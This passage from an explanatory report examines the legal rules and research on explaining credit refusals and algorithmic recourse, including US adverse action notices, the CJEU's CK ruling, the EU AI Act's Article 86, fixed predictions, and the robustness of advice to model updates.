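If the bank used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to give her the credit score it used and up to four factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. This list cannot replace the reasons for the refusal, so she may get two lists that don't match. Her rights can also depend on where the bank got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a lender that refuses a borrower after looking at her rental history. Her rights then depend on how the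 lender obtained the record.

Congress hoped that the notice would help people get credit later, according to a 1976 Senate report cited in the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Lenders who had to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate, and applicants who knew the reasons could improve their credit or correct a mistake. But the regulation requires lenders to give only the reasons, so applicants have to work out for themselves how to improve.

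### Two withdrawn circulars and a new rule

The CFPB wrote that circular for lenders whose models are too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. It told them they must still give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. A footnote adds that many explanation methods only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate. That requirement would apply to the linear approximations that Rawal and Lakkaraju fitted around individual people, which often led to proposed changes that didn't work. A second circular, 2023-03, covered how lenders should use the CFPB's sample notice forms.

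The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents (Federal Register, 2025). It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but it will not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviews them. It does not appear to have reinstated either circular since.

The first circular mostly restated the Act, the regulation and the official comments, and its withdrawal changed none of these. The applicant's bank still has to give her accurate reasons, however complex its model is. But she can no longer point to a current statement from the regulator that complexity is no excuse, and the CFPB announced in the withdrawal notice that it was reducing its enforcement to what the law strictly requires.

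The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, but it did not change the adverse action notice. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), was published on 22 April and took effect on 21 July. The rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, restricts special credit programs for disadvantaged groups, and states that ECOA does not allow disparate impact claims. Such claims challenge policies that look neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group without a legitimate justification.

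This last change matters mostly to auditors. If a summary shows that women must raise their income far more than men to get approved, that is the kind of evidence used in a disparate-impact claim, but in the CFPB's view ECOA no longer allows such claims. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows them, though it has allowed them under the Fair Housing Act. A rule that women should marry, like the one in the German Credit summary, is more serious for a lender because it suggests that the model uses marital status directly, which ECOA still prohibits.

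The rule may not last. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the National Consumer Law Center, describes a lawsuit in the District of Columbia seeking to strike it down. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed another in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to the law center's press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The center is helping to represent them.

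Colorado is going further than the federal rules. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks there must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers from 1 January 2027. If they use AI to refuse a loan, they must show the customer all the data the AI used and let her correct mistakes. The state's newly adopted rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

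A right to correct data may help some applicants more than any advice. If the woman in the example has been in her job for six years and the bank's records are wrong, correcting them would add 40 points and get her the loan. A method that searches for recourse would not find this correction, because it treats her recorded data as correct.

### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The most important recent decision in the European Union concerns a phone contract for €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused a customer, identified in the case as CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment to rate her credit standing as insufficient. According to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was actually good.

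CK asked how the assessment worked. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information, or at least had not properly explained why it couldn't. The court enforcing the ruling then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to do.

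The CJEU ruled in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. But it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

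That last suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company could tell the applicant in the example that she would have passed with card debt of $3,000. The Court presented this as one suitable way to explain a decision, but did not make it compulsory or require that the person be able to make the change. A company could tell a 25-year-old that the result would have been different at 40, which might help her contest the decision but doesn't give her a change she can make.

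A recourse summary alone would probably not satisfy the judgment, because it describes changes for a group and CK was entitled to learn how the company had used her own data. Alongside an individual explanation, a summary could still be useful for showing whether other people with similar data face the same obstacle.

The Court also limited how far companies can rely on trade secrets. If a company believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law may not set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

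The duty can fall on a credit agency even when another company makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The law firm Arthur Cox describes the ruling in its note *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

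### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also lets an applicant ask the bank, as the organisation using the AI system, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the bank relies on a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, and the applicant believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* lists credit scoring among the high-risk uses.

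Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. The GDPR will often provide one when a refusal is fully automated, so Article 86 may matter most when a loan officer decides with help from a score. The article does not mention what would have changed the result, so the CJEU judgment gives better support to an applicant who wants a counterfactual.

It is not entirely clear whether she can use Article 86 yet, but it appears to have applied since August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July, amended the AI Act and delayed parts of it. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, ai-act-law.eu's unofficial copy of the amended article on dates, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. For credit scoring and similar uses, it delays the first three sections of Chapter III until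 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so this delay does not appear to cover it.

But the delayed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A bank could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system in the legal sense, and so owes no explanation under Article 86. An applicant could reply that lawmakers would have delayed Article 86 too if they had wanted that result. Until a court decides, she would do better to rely on the GDPR.

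### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose the American bank also has a recourse summary, and 50 of its refused applicants have been in their jobs for less than two years, earn between $50,000 and $59,999 and owe more than half their card limit. Cutting card debt to 30% of the limit would get 20 of them approved. Doing both that and moving up one $10,000 income band would get 45 approved in total. The summary has room for only one rule for this group, and its rule is to make both changes. The bank could then explain one of these refusals in three ways.

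| Type of explanation | What the applicant would read |
|---|---|
| List of reasons | Length of employment; credit card balances |
| Individual counterfactual | You would have been approved with card debt of $3,000 instead of $7,000 |
| Group rule | People like you need to cut card debt to 30% of their limit and earn $10,000 more |

The counterfactual is the most useful of these to her, but a bank that sent it instead of the list would break the American rules. Her biggest gap compared with people who just pass is her time in her job, which the counterfactual omits. The group rule also omits it and includes income, where her gap is only ten points, so she might think her income was a principal reason for the refusal.

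Nothing in the comments prevents the bank from sending the list, which would show how she compares with other applicants, and adding the counterfactual below it to show what would have been enough for approval.

### Four assumptions behind the advice

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) group counterfactuals with lists of reasons because both pick out a few features and withhold the rest. They argue that such explanations help people only under assumptions that are easy to overlook. All of these assumptions cause trouble for the applicant in the example.

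One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action in the real world. She could get down to 30% of her card limit by paying off $4,000 of her $7,000 balance, or to 29% by persuading the card company to raise her limit to $24,000. It isn't clear from the counterfactual whether the second option counts. "Earn more" is even vaguer, and people usually do it by changing jobs, which sets their time in the job back to zero. She would lose no points because she is already in the lowest band for time in the job, but someone with five years in the same job would lose 40 points and have to earn $40,000 more to make up for them.

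Explanations that recommend the smallest or easiest change also assume that the data alone are enough to compare features. Wachter and colleagues measure a change relative to the spread of people's values, and Ustun and colleagues measure it in percentiles. Either way, paying off $4,000 counts as equally hard for two women with the same recorded data, even if one has $20,000 in the bank and the other has nothing left at the end of the month.

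The third assumption is that a feature matters only for the decision in question. If the applicant pays off the $4,000 from her emergency savings, she gets the loan but may be unable to pay for a car repair. At an interest rate of 20%, the payment would also save her $800 a year, so it might be sensible even if the bank refused her again. A measure of cost based only on the loan decision leaves out both effects.

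Finally, the advice assumes that the model won't change before she reapplies, which the bank may not be able to promise. Barocas and colleagues also mention the assumption that a decision has only two outcomes. Loans also have interest rates, so an applicant who barely qualifies with exactly 200 points might get an offer she would rather decline.

A bank could try to solve some of these problems by learning more about the applicant, including her savings, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because an explanation meant to respect her autonomy would then require the bank to intrude further into her life. Without such knowledge, the bank has to guess which change suits her, and that choice gives it considerable power. For instance, it could steer her towards moving her card debt into one of its own products.

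Offering more options would leave more of the choice to her, but each added option also reveals more about the model, which lenders usually want to keep hidden. The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets lets a court or authority settle this conflict in an individual case, but it would be far too slow for deciding what to put in every refusal letter.

### Whether a group rule is good advice

The group rule may also not work for her, because the bank did not choose it for her specifically. Of the 50 people it covers, five would still be refused after cutting their debt and earning $10,000 more. The bank could identify them by running the model once for each person, but the applicants can't do that themselves. If the bank sends out the rule without this check, it lets five people spend months or years on changes it could have known would fail.

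The rule also requires more than necessary of 20 people, including this applicant, who would be approved if they only cut their debt. An auditor would probably still prefer it, because the easier change would leave 30 people refused instead of five. But the rule could make approval seem out of reach to the applicant, who can cut her debt this year, and she might give up.

Some people in the group may be unable to follow the rule. An analyst can exclude changes to age or race for everybody, but income is harder to classify. Most people can raise their income in principle, but someone who lives on a disability pension may not be able to. If the data record the amount of income but not its source, the program cannot treat that person differently.

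Evidence on what people want from such advice also supports tailoring it to each person. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, people's own earlier choices were a much better guide to what they wanted than a shared ranking of difficulty. An applicant could use a phone to make the 25 choices from the study's first interview in a few minutes.

An older and larger study casts doubt on whether people want small changes. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, showed suggested changes to 362 participants. Whether people accepted a suggestion did not depend on how far it was from their present situation. They were most willing to act on the smallest change, but beyond that their willingness stayed about the same as the distance grew. This is a problem for nearly every method in the field, because these methods try to keep the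 distance or cost low. It is less of a problem for group rules than for individual advice, since a rule that asks for somewhat more than necessary might not put many people off, though it would still waste their effort.

Some researchers let applicants adjust the advice. *GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) presents an interactive tool that lets people state how hard each feature is for them to change, set limits on it and get new suggestions. In a study with 41 participants, people preferred these personalised plans to generic ones. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that asks the person to choose between a few options and, after each answer, updates its estimate of how hard each change would be for her. In its experiments, the program found good plans after a handful of rounds.

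These methods account for how hard a change is for each person, but they don't show whether she would make it. Accepting a suggestion in a study is weak evidence that she would. A more convincing test would follow people a real lender refused and record what they changed and whether they got a loan.

Sometimes the applicant may only need to provide more information, without changing anything in her life. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026), in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, consider people who apply with only basic information because the rest is private or takes time to collect. Most methods assume that the model already has all the applicant's information. Theirs looks for further information that would give her new ways to get approved, and weighs its value against the burden of providing it. On seven public datasets, it needed substantially less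 information than existing methods while predicting about as accurately.

Suppose the woman in the example earns another $30,000 from freelance work but left it out because the form asked only for her salary. Sending proof of it would bring her to exactly 200 points. She might not learn this from the notice, because under Regulation B a bank that has enough data to decide cannot give missing information as its reason for a refusal. She would read "income" and might conclude that she needs a better job. A group rule of "earn $10,000 more" would encourage the same mistake.

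A summary is more useful to her before she applies, when the bank has not yet run its model on her data and cannot give her an individual explanation. She could learn from a published rule that people in new jobs with high card debt usually have to reduce the debt first, and she could do so before risking a refusal. The bank would have to print the rule's success rate beside it, so that she knows it works for 45 people in 50 and does not guarantee approval. It should also give the success rate for the easier change, which works for 20 in 50.

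She could then ask the bank about her own case without formally applying. Under the CFPB's comments, if the bank evaluates her information and tells her it would not approve the loan, her enquiry counts as an application and the rules on notices apply. She would be entitled to the bank's reasons and could compare them with the published rule.

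## When no change helps, or the advice stops working

The group rule in the last section fails for five of the 50 people. A different change might get them a loan, or perhaps nothing they can do would. Even the other 45 may still be refused if the bank replaces its model before they reapply.

### Listing every state a person can reach

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, test for fixed predictions by going through all the possibilities. They write down the rules on what may change, list every state a person can reach under those rules, and run the classifier on each one. They call the list a reachable set:

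R(x) = {x + a : a is a permitted change for a person with data x}

If the classifier approves at least one state on the list of states a person can reach, she has recourse. If it refuses every state on the list and the list is complete, her prediction is fixed. If it refuses every state but the list is incomplete, it is unknown whether she has recourse.

Suppose a classifier uses two yes/no features: whether an applicant has ever defaulted on a loan, and whether she has a guarantor. It approves only applicants who have a guarantor and have never defaulted. An applicant can gain or lose a guarantor, but the default feature can only change from no to yes.

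| Ever defaulted | Guarantor | Decision now | States within reach | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Refused | All four | Find a guarantor |
| No | Yes | Approved | All four | Not needed |
| Yes | No | Refused | Defaulted, with or without a guarantor | None |
| Yes | Yes | Refused | Defaulted, with or without a guarantor | None |

A past defaulter can reach only two states, and the classifier rejects her in both. A search that ignored the rule that a default can't be undone would recommend erasing it.

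Even the most accurate classifier can deny people and leave them no way to change the decision. In the paper's example of 150 people, it approves everyone except repeat applicants aged 60 or over. Nobody can get younger or stop being a repeat applicant, so all 42 people in that group have fixed predictions, although 15 of them would have repaid.

Real data needs more rules, and many of them link features. For example, gaining two years of account history also makes a person two years older. To build the list, the program finds the smallest permitted change, records the result, excludes that change and searches again until no permitted changes are left. It saves time by handling unrelated features separately and combining the results. Numerical features have to be grouped into bands, because otherwise the list would never end. The list depends only on the person and the rules, so an auditor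 can reuse it for any classifier.

It is sometimes possible to show that a person has recourse without running the classifier. Suppose the person's reachable set contains 12% of all the people in the data who repaid. If the classifier wrongly refuses fewer than 12% of all those who repaid, it must approve someone in the set, so the person has recourse.

### Fixed predictions in lending data

Kothari and colleagues applied only rules that nobody would dispute to three lending datasets: HELOC, German Credit, and Give Me Some Credit, which covers 120,268 borrowers. The table shows the share of refused people with fixed predictions.

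| Data | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German Credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

Many people face further limits, such as a fixed pension, so the true shares without recourse are probably higher. The calculated shares also depend on how far the analyst lets each feature move. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) shows this for models that predict from labelled examples in their input. Everyone has recourse if features have no limits and people can change at least one of them, but some people may have none if all features have limits and at least one cannot be changed. An auditor who lets income rise without limit may therefore find that everyone has recourse, so she should publish her limits with the result.

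On HELOC, the random forest and the XGBoost model were about equally accurate, but the share of refused applicants who could do nothing to change the decision was nine percentage points higher for the random forest. Kothari and colleagues suggest that a lender in this position should choose XGBoost. However, *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) reports a share of 53.1% for an XGBoost model on the same data and again 31.3% for a random forest. The type of model is a poor guide, so an auditor has to test the particular model that the bank will use. A bank can also drop features that cause fixed predictions or add ones that people can change. The bank has its own reason to do this, because it never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid, and those with fixed predictions can never get a loan and show that refusing them was a mistake.

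Methods that search for individual changes are unreliable at detecting fixed predictions. Kothari and colleagues tested Ustun's integer program and DiCE, which looks for several different counterfactuals per person. Depending on the data and model, 2.2% to 57.7% of refused people received a change that broke the rules. For logistic regression on HELOC, Ustun's method proposed a change to 85.9% of refused people, though only 77.8% had recourse, and 41.1% received an impossible change. Such errors can be hard to spot by eye because a proposal may change many features. With the XGBoost model on HELOC, about 27% of people were told to change five or more at once.

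DiCE also misses changes that would work. It found no such change for 42.7% of the people whom that XGBoost model refused, but about half of them did have recourse.

The two methods can enforce rules about single features, but not rules that link features. When Kothari and colleagues kept only simple rules, such as that some features can only increase, Ustun's method appeared to find recourse for about 99% of refused people on HELOC. The proof of a fixed prediction described in the first section therefore holds only under the rules the analyst could include, and leaving some out makes recourse look more available than it is.

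### Reasons that lead nowhere

Lenders often choose the reasons in a refusal letter by feature attribution, which scores how much each feature contributed to the decision. Two common methods are LIME, which fits a simple model around the applicant's data, and SHAP, which uses game theory to divide responsibility for the decision among the features. Neither method tests whether changing a feature would get the applicant approved.

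Cheon and colleagues propose a responsiveness score that does:

score of feature j = share of the permitted changes to j that lead to approval

In one example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The classifier would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so loans score 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because she cannot change it.

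A change can score high and still be hard to make. If an applicant needs an income of $1 million and an analyst lets income take any value up to $1 billion, more than 99% of the possible values would get her approved, so income would score almost as high as the guarantor.

The researchers compared each attribution method's four highest-ranked features with these scores. For logistic regression on HELOC, 92.7% of LIME's explanations and 77.3% of SHAP's contained no feature that would help if the person changed it alone. Restricting the lists to features people can change reduced these figures only to 76.8% and 70.3%.

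Part of this failure was unavoidable, because only 41.0% of the people this model refused could get approved by changing one feature. Another 36.8% had to change at least two together, and 22.2% had fixed predictions, so no list of single features could have met the test for either group. SHAP named a helpful feature for 22.7% of refused people, or just over half of those it could have helped. LIME did so for 7.3%, or fewer than one in five of those it could have helped. On German Credit, SHAP named no helpful feature for anyone, although 74.2% of refused people had one.

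Advice that names a helpful feature can still mislead if it leaves out the amount or direction of the change. An XGBoost model rejected one applicant who used 99% of her available credit. It would have approved her at 66% or 50%, but not at 55%. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, changing income would lead to approval only if it fell by at least 581. A summary that said only "use less credit" could leave the first applicant rejected, and "earn more" would not help the second.

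For people with fixed predictions, Cheon and colleagues suggest that a lender withhold the explanation and notify the model's developers or a regulator. An American bank still owes the applicant its reasons, as the last section explained, so it would be better to give those reasons and warn her that no change she can make would alter the model's decision. People who must change several features together need a warning that changing only one may not be enough.

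### A rule for who has no way out

An auditor can use a reachable set to determine whether one person has recourse, but also wants to know what the people without recourse have in common. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) look for groups in which everyone has a fixed prediction. They call each group a confined region and describe it by a range for each feature, such as "male and aged 21 to 25".

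Checking only the people in a dataset can miss others whom no change would help. Using the HELOC dataset, Lawless and colleagues examined 155 groups of people who shared characteristics that nobody can change. In the training data, everyone had recourse in 91.6% of the groups. The true figure was only 54.2%, because some groups could include people without recourse who were missing from the data. A lender would encounter them only after it had started using the model.

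Their program, ReVer, instead looks for a proof that covers everyone who could belong to a group. Suppose approval requires 200 points. People aged 21 to 25 get 40 points for their age, and nobody can get more than 60 for debt or 90 for income. These add up to at most 190 points, so no one of that age can pass. Farkas' lemma guarantees that when a set of linear conditions cannot all be met, some weighted sum of them produces a contradiction like this one. ReVer searches for the group and the proof together and returns the largest group it can find. It took less than five seconds on average.

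Lawless and colleagues used ReVer to audit Pennsylvania's risk assessment for criminal sentencing, a points system with 37 features that classes people with fewer than 5 points as low-risk. They let every feature change except age and sex, so even a person's criminal record could change. ReVer still found two groups that could never count as low-risk. Descriptions of such groups can be as short as "male and aged 21 to 25". The audit needed only the published points system and no data about offenders.

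ReVer works only for linear classifiers, and its list of confined regions can get long. The researchers found at least 100 on each of the three datasets in the main tests. A summary would have room for only the largest few, with a count of the people those regions leave out.

### How a summary should count them

Recourse loss counts both people whom no change can help and people for whom the summary missed a change that would help. In the earlier example with 100 refused applicants, the summary worked for 61 and failed for 39. If reachable sets show that 22 of the 39 have fixed predictions, then no change could have helped those 22.

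| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| The assigned change works | 61 |
| Another change would work, but the summary doesn't assign it | 17 |
| No permitted change works | 22 |

Of 100 refused people, 78 have recourse, and the summary works for 61 of them. That is 61% of everyone refused and 78% of those with recourse. Applicants can use the first figure to judge their chances, while the second measures how good the summary is. An auditor needs both, because with only the second, a classifier that left 90 of 100 refused people without recourse would look perfect as long as the summary helped the other ten.

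She should also break down the last row by group and describe the people in it, using confined regions where possible. A separate row should hold people whose position is unknown because their reachable set is incomplete, and people covered only by a FACTS result of "no recourses", which does not prove that they have none.

These counts would have helped readers interpret the AReS result of 39.87% for a random forest on German Credit. If 28.6% of the people refused by that forest had fixed predictions, as with the forest Kothari and colleagues trained, they would account for just under half of the failures. For about 31% of refused people, a workable change would have existed but the summary would not have provided it. This estimate is rough because the two forests may differ a lot.

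### When the bank updates its model

A change that works today can fail after the classifier is updated. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) were the first to measure this, in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*. They trained a classifier on older data, computed a change for each refused person, then trained the same kind of classifier on newer data and checked whether it would approve people who had made the change. The table shows the percentage of changes that failed when they replaced a classifier trained on bail records from 1978 with one trained on records from 1980.

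| Classifier | Ustun's method | Wachter's method |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| Support vector machine | 3.1 | 100 |
| Small neural network | 19.3 | 91.4 |
| Large neural network | 0 | 0.1 |
| Random forest | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| XGBoost | 0 | 0.5 |

Advice can stop working even when the classifier is accurate. Logistic regression was 94% accurate on the older data and 95.4% on the newer, yet nearly all its advice stopped working. No type of classifier is always safe. The random forest did well here, but more than a third of its advice failed when the researchers replaced German Credit with the corrected version of the data. When they moved from school records in Jordan to records in Kuwait, at least 30% of the advice failed in every case where the methods had found any. Those two datasets had fewer than 130 students each, too few for the exact figures to be reliable.

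Easy changes tend to expire first, because a search for the smallest change stops just past the boundary between refusal and approval. Rawal and colleagues derive a formula for a linear classifier whose boundary moves by a distance δ against the applicants:

share of advice that fails = 1 − e^(−ρδ)

Here 1/ρ is the average distance by which the advice overshoots the old boundary. If the average overshoot is two points and the boundary moves by one, 39% of the advice fails. If the average overshoot is one point, 63% fails. The formula is a rough model because it assumes that the search is equally likely to stop at every step.

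*Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) cites earlier evidence that advice can fail even without new data, when a lender retrains its model from different starting weights or with a single record left out.

### The cost of a safety margin

One answer is to ask people for more than today's model requires. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced a method called ROAR for this purpose. It looks for the change x'' that minimises

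the worst loss over all permitted shifts in the model + λ × the cost of moving from x to x''

The loss is high when the shifted model would refuse the person. The program finds the shift that raises the loss most for the current advice, adjusts the advice to withstand it, and repeats until the advice stops changing. The table compares ROAR with Ustun's method for logistic regression. Each cell shows the average size of the change and the share of advice that still worked with the new model.

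| Data | Ustun's method | ROAR |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit, corrected | 0.85, 53% | 3.13, 94% |
| Small-business loans, later years | 1.50, 16% | 3.14, 98% |
| Students, another school | 5.29, 43% | 10.88, 67% |

The advice lasted much better, but people had to change two to nearly four times as much. Some would presumably give up, and the table doesn't count that as a failure.

Part of the extra effort comes from excessive caution about how a model may shift. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) lets every weight in the model move by up to a fixed amount, so in the worst case they all move against the applicant. If she has a value of 1 on each of ten features, her score can drop by 1 when each weight can fall by 0.1, but by at most 0.1 when the weights can fall by only 0.1 in total. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) limits the overall shift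 in this way and gives an algorithm that provably finds the best advice for linear and closely related models. Its measure of effort and risk of failure combined was sometimes lower by several orders of magnitude. This improvement holds only if actual updates stay within the tighter limit, which a bank could check against its past models.

### People who miss the target

Advice can also fail because the person doesn't follow it exactly. Someone who needs a raise of $500 may get $505 or $499.95. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, let her choose how much risk of failure to accept. For a linear classifier and random errors with a normal distribution, the risk is

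1 − Φ(m / σ)

where m is the margin by which the advice clears the boundary, σ is the typical size of the error in the same units, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. With no margin, the risk is 50%. If people usually land within about $100 of the target, aiming $128 above the minimum reduces the risk to 10%, and aiming $164 above it reduces the risk to 5%.

The method, PROBE, produced changes that required about a third as much effort as those of ROAR and a similar method, and were more robust to these errors. But in the formula, errors are as likely to be too high as too low, whereas people who struggle with a difficult change will mostly fall short, so their true risk is higher.

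This makes the shared changes in a summary look somewhat better. For the three applicants who needed to raise their income by 1, 2 and 6 bands, a fixed rule of six bands gives the first two some margin if they fall short or the bank becomes stricter, but gives the third none. GLOBE-CE wastes less effort but leaves everyone close to the decision boundary.

### A rule that takes four years

The AReS rule for German Credit that asks for four years in a skilled job is especially likely to stop working, because a bank may update its model several times during those years. If each yearly update invalidated 10% of the advice that still worked, 66% of the original advice would work after four years. If each update invalidated 25%, only 32% would. Someone who needs to pay off a debt within six months may finish before the model is updated.

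De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) show in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* that advice can also expire when the model stays the same, because prices, incomes and other features follow trends. They prove that for any fixed safety margin, some trend will eventually invalidate the advice. In their simulations, existing robust methods failed more often as the trends grew stronger.

If the requirements change while someone is following the advice, asking for new advice at the end doesn't solve the problem. De Toni and colleagues imagine Alice, who spends years on a degree because a lender's model favours graduates. If the requirements have changed by the time she finishes, following the new advice will take more time, and the requirements may change again before she is done. Someone repaying a debt can respond to a new target by paying more, but can't speed up a requirement such as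 four years in a job.

A group rule adds another risk, because everyone who follows it aims for the same threshold. If the rule requires four years in a job and the bank's next model requires five, the people who waited exactly four years may all be rejected.

De Toni and colleagues propose forecasting how people's data will develop and choosing a change that will work by the time they complete it. This did better in their simulations, but it depends on a good forecast. In *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025), Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues train a program to give advice that should last for a set period. They score it on both how many people manage to follow the advice and how many of those get accepted, so advice that hardly anyone can follow scores poorly. In simulations, the program balanced these two goals better than existing methods. It also allows for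 competition from other applicants who follow the advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025), covered in the next section, studies what happens when a lender retrains its model on such applicants.

An auditor can estimate how long a summary will stay valid by repeating the 2020 test with the bank's own records. She would build a summary for the model the bank used four years ago and count how many of its rules still work. Beside each rule, the bank should then print the date, the expected time to complete each change and the share of old rules that still work.

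### Who should carry the risk

All these safety margins make the applicant do more so that the lender can change its model freely. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that this is unfair because advice is an implicit contract between lender and applicant. In 7,020 runs on 39 datasets, they found that more durable advice tended to push people towards profiles common among successful members of the majority, and to widen the gaps between groups in how much people had to change.

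The gap may have widened partly because costs rose for both groups. If their average costs rise from 1 and 1.2 to 2 and 2.4, the gap doubles, although the second group's cost is still 20% higher. But the advice also became less like the data of successful people in the applicant's own group, which higher costs alone would not necessarily cause.

Ganesh and colleagues want lenders to share the work. At each update, a lender would train several models of about equal accuracy and use the one that honours the most past advice. If a random new model would honour one person's advice with probability p, the chance that at least one of k models does so is

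1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.5 and ten models, this is 99.9%. The extra work is modest, since developers usually train many models anyway.

The formula applies to one person at a time, but a bank has to use the same model for everyone. Suppose Ann's advice works under half the candidate models and Ben's works only under the other half. The formula gives each of them a 99.9% chance that their advice works under at least one model, but no model works for both. In the experiments, choosing among 10 or 100 models helped most where about half the advice would have survived anyway, and made little difference where almost none would have. The benefit is also limited to that bank, because another lender, using a different model, may still refuse the applicant.

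A bank could go further and promise to approve anyone who followed its advice, whatever its new model predicts. Rawal and colleagues consider it critical that lenders honour their advice, because failing to do so harms applicants and damages lenders' credibility. Suppose 30 people have followed the old advice, but the new model would reject them all. It predicts that six would default, losing the bank $6,000 each, and that the other 24 would bring in $1,000 each. If those predictions are right, keeping the promise would cost the bank $12,000, or $400 per person.

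The bank might reasonably accept that cost in order to be trusted, but other people would be harmed too. The six who default would have debts they can't repay, and Ganesh and colleagues warn that lending to people who are very unlikely to repay can be predatory. New applicants with the same data as the 30 would also be refused, while the 30 got their loans.

An expiry date would limit the cost of honouring advice. A one-year promise would be long enough for most debt repayments, and the bank could estimate its losses from past updates. The rule about four years in a job would need a promise of at least four years. If the bank considers that too risky, it should not offer the rule as advice, because the applicant would be taking the same risk with far less information.

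## Changing the decision without changing the risk

The 30 people in the last example had all done what the bank advised, yet the new model predicted that six of them would default. The methods described so far look for changes that alter the classifier's decision, but don't check whether those changes make the person more likely to repay. To find that out, a bank has to know how the features affect each other and which affect repayment.

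### When one change moves another feature

Counterfactual explanations tell people where they need to get to but not how to get there, as Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, point out. Suppose a bank approves anyone for whom

income + 2 × savings ≥ 60

with both amounts in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 5 scores 50. If her savings stay the same, her income must rise by 10. But people who earn more often save more. If her savings grow by 0.25 for each extra unit of income, each unit adds 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 points, and a rise of 10 / 1.5, or about 6.7, is enough.

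Ignoring such effects can also produce advice that fails. Suppose the better-paid job is in an expensive city, and her savings shrink by 0.25 for each extra unit of income. Each extra unit of income then adds only 0.5 points to her score. If her income rose by 10 units, she would score 55, and the bank would refuse her again. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, following a counterfactual is guaranteed to work only if the features it changes do not affect any others.

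Their alternative, causal recourse, searches for the easiest action and takes its side effects into account. It needs a structural causal model, which has an equation for each feature in terms of the features that affect it, plus a remainder for everything else about the person. In the first version of the example, the equation is

savings = 0.25 × income + u

The program works out the applicant's remainder, u = 5 − 0.25 × 40 = −5. It then sets her income to a new value and recomputes her savings with the same remainder. An income of 46.7, for example, gives savings of 6.7 and a score of 60.

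Karimi and colleagues tested causal recourse on 50 refused applicants in the German Credit dataset, using four features. The actions that earlier methods recommended required 39% more effort on average for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree. One 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years under the ordinary counterfactual, but only one year under causal recourse if he also asked for $800 less, which would shorten his repayment period. These reductions in effort hold only if the causal model is right. The researchers assumed which features affect which and fitted linear equations to the data.

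### Changing a mere sign of good credit

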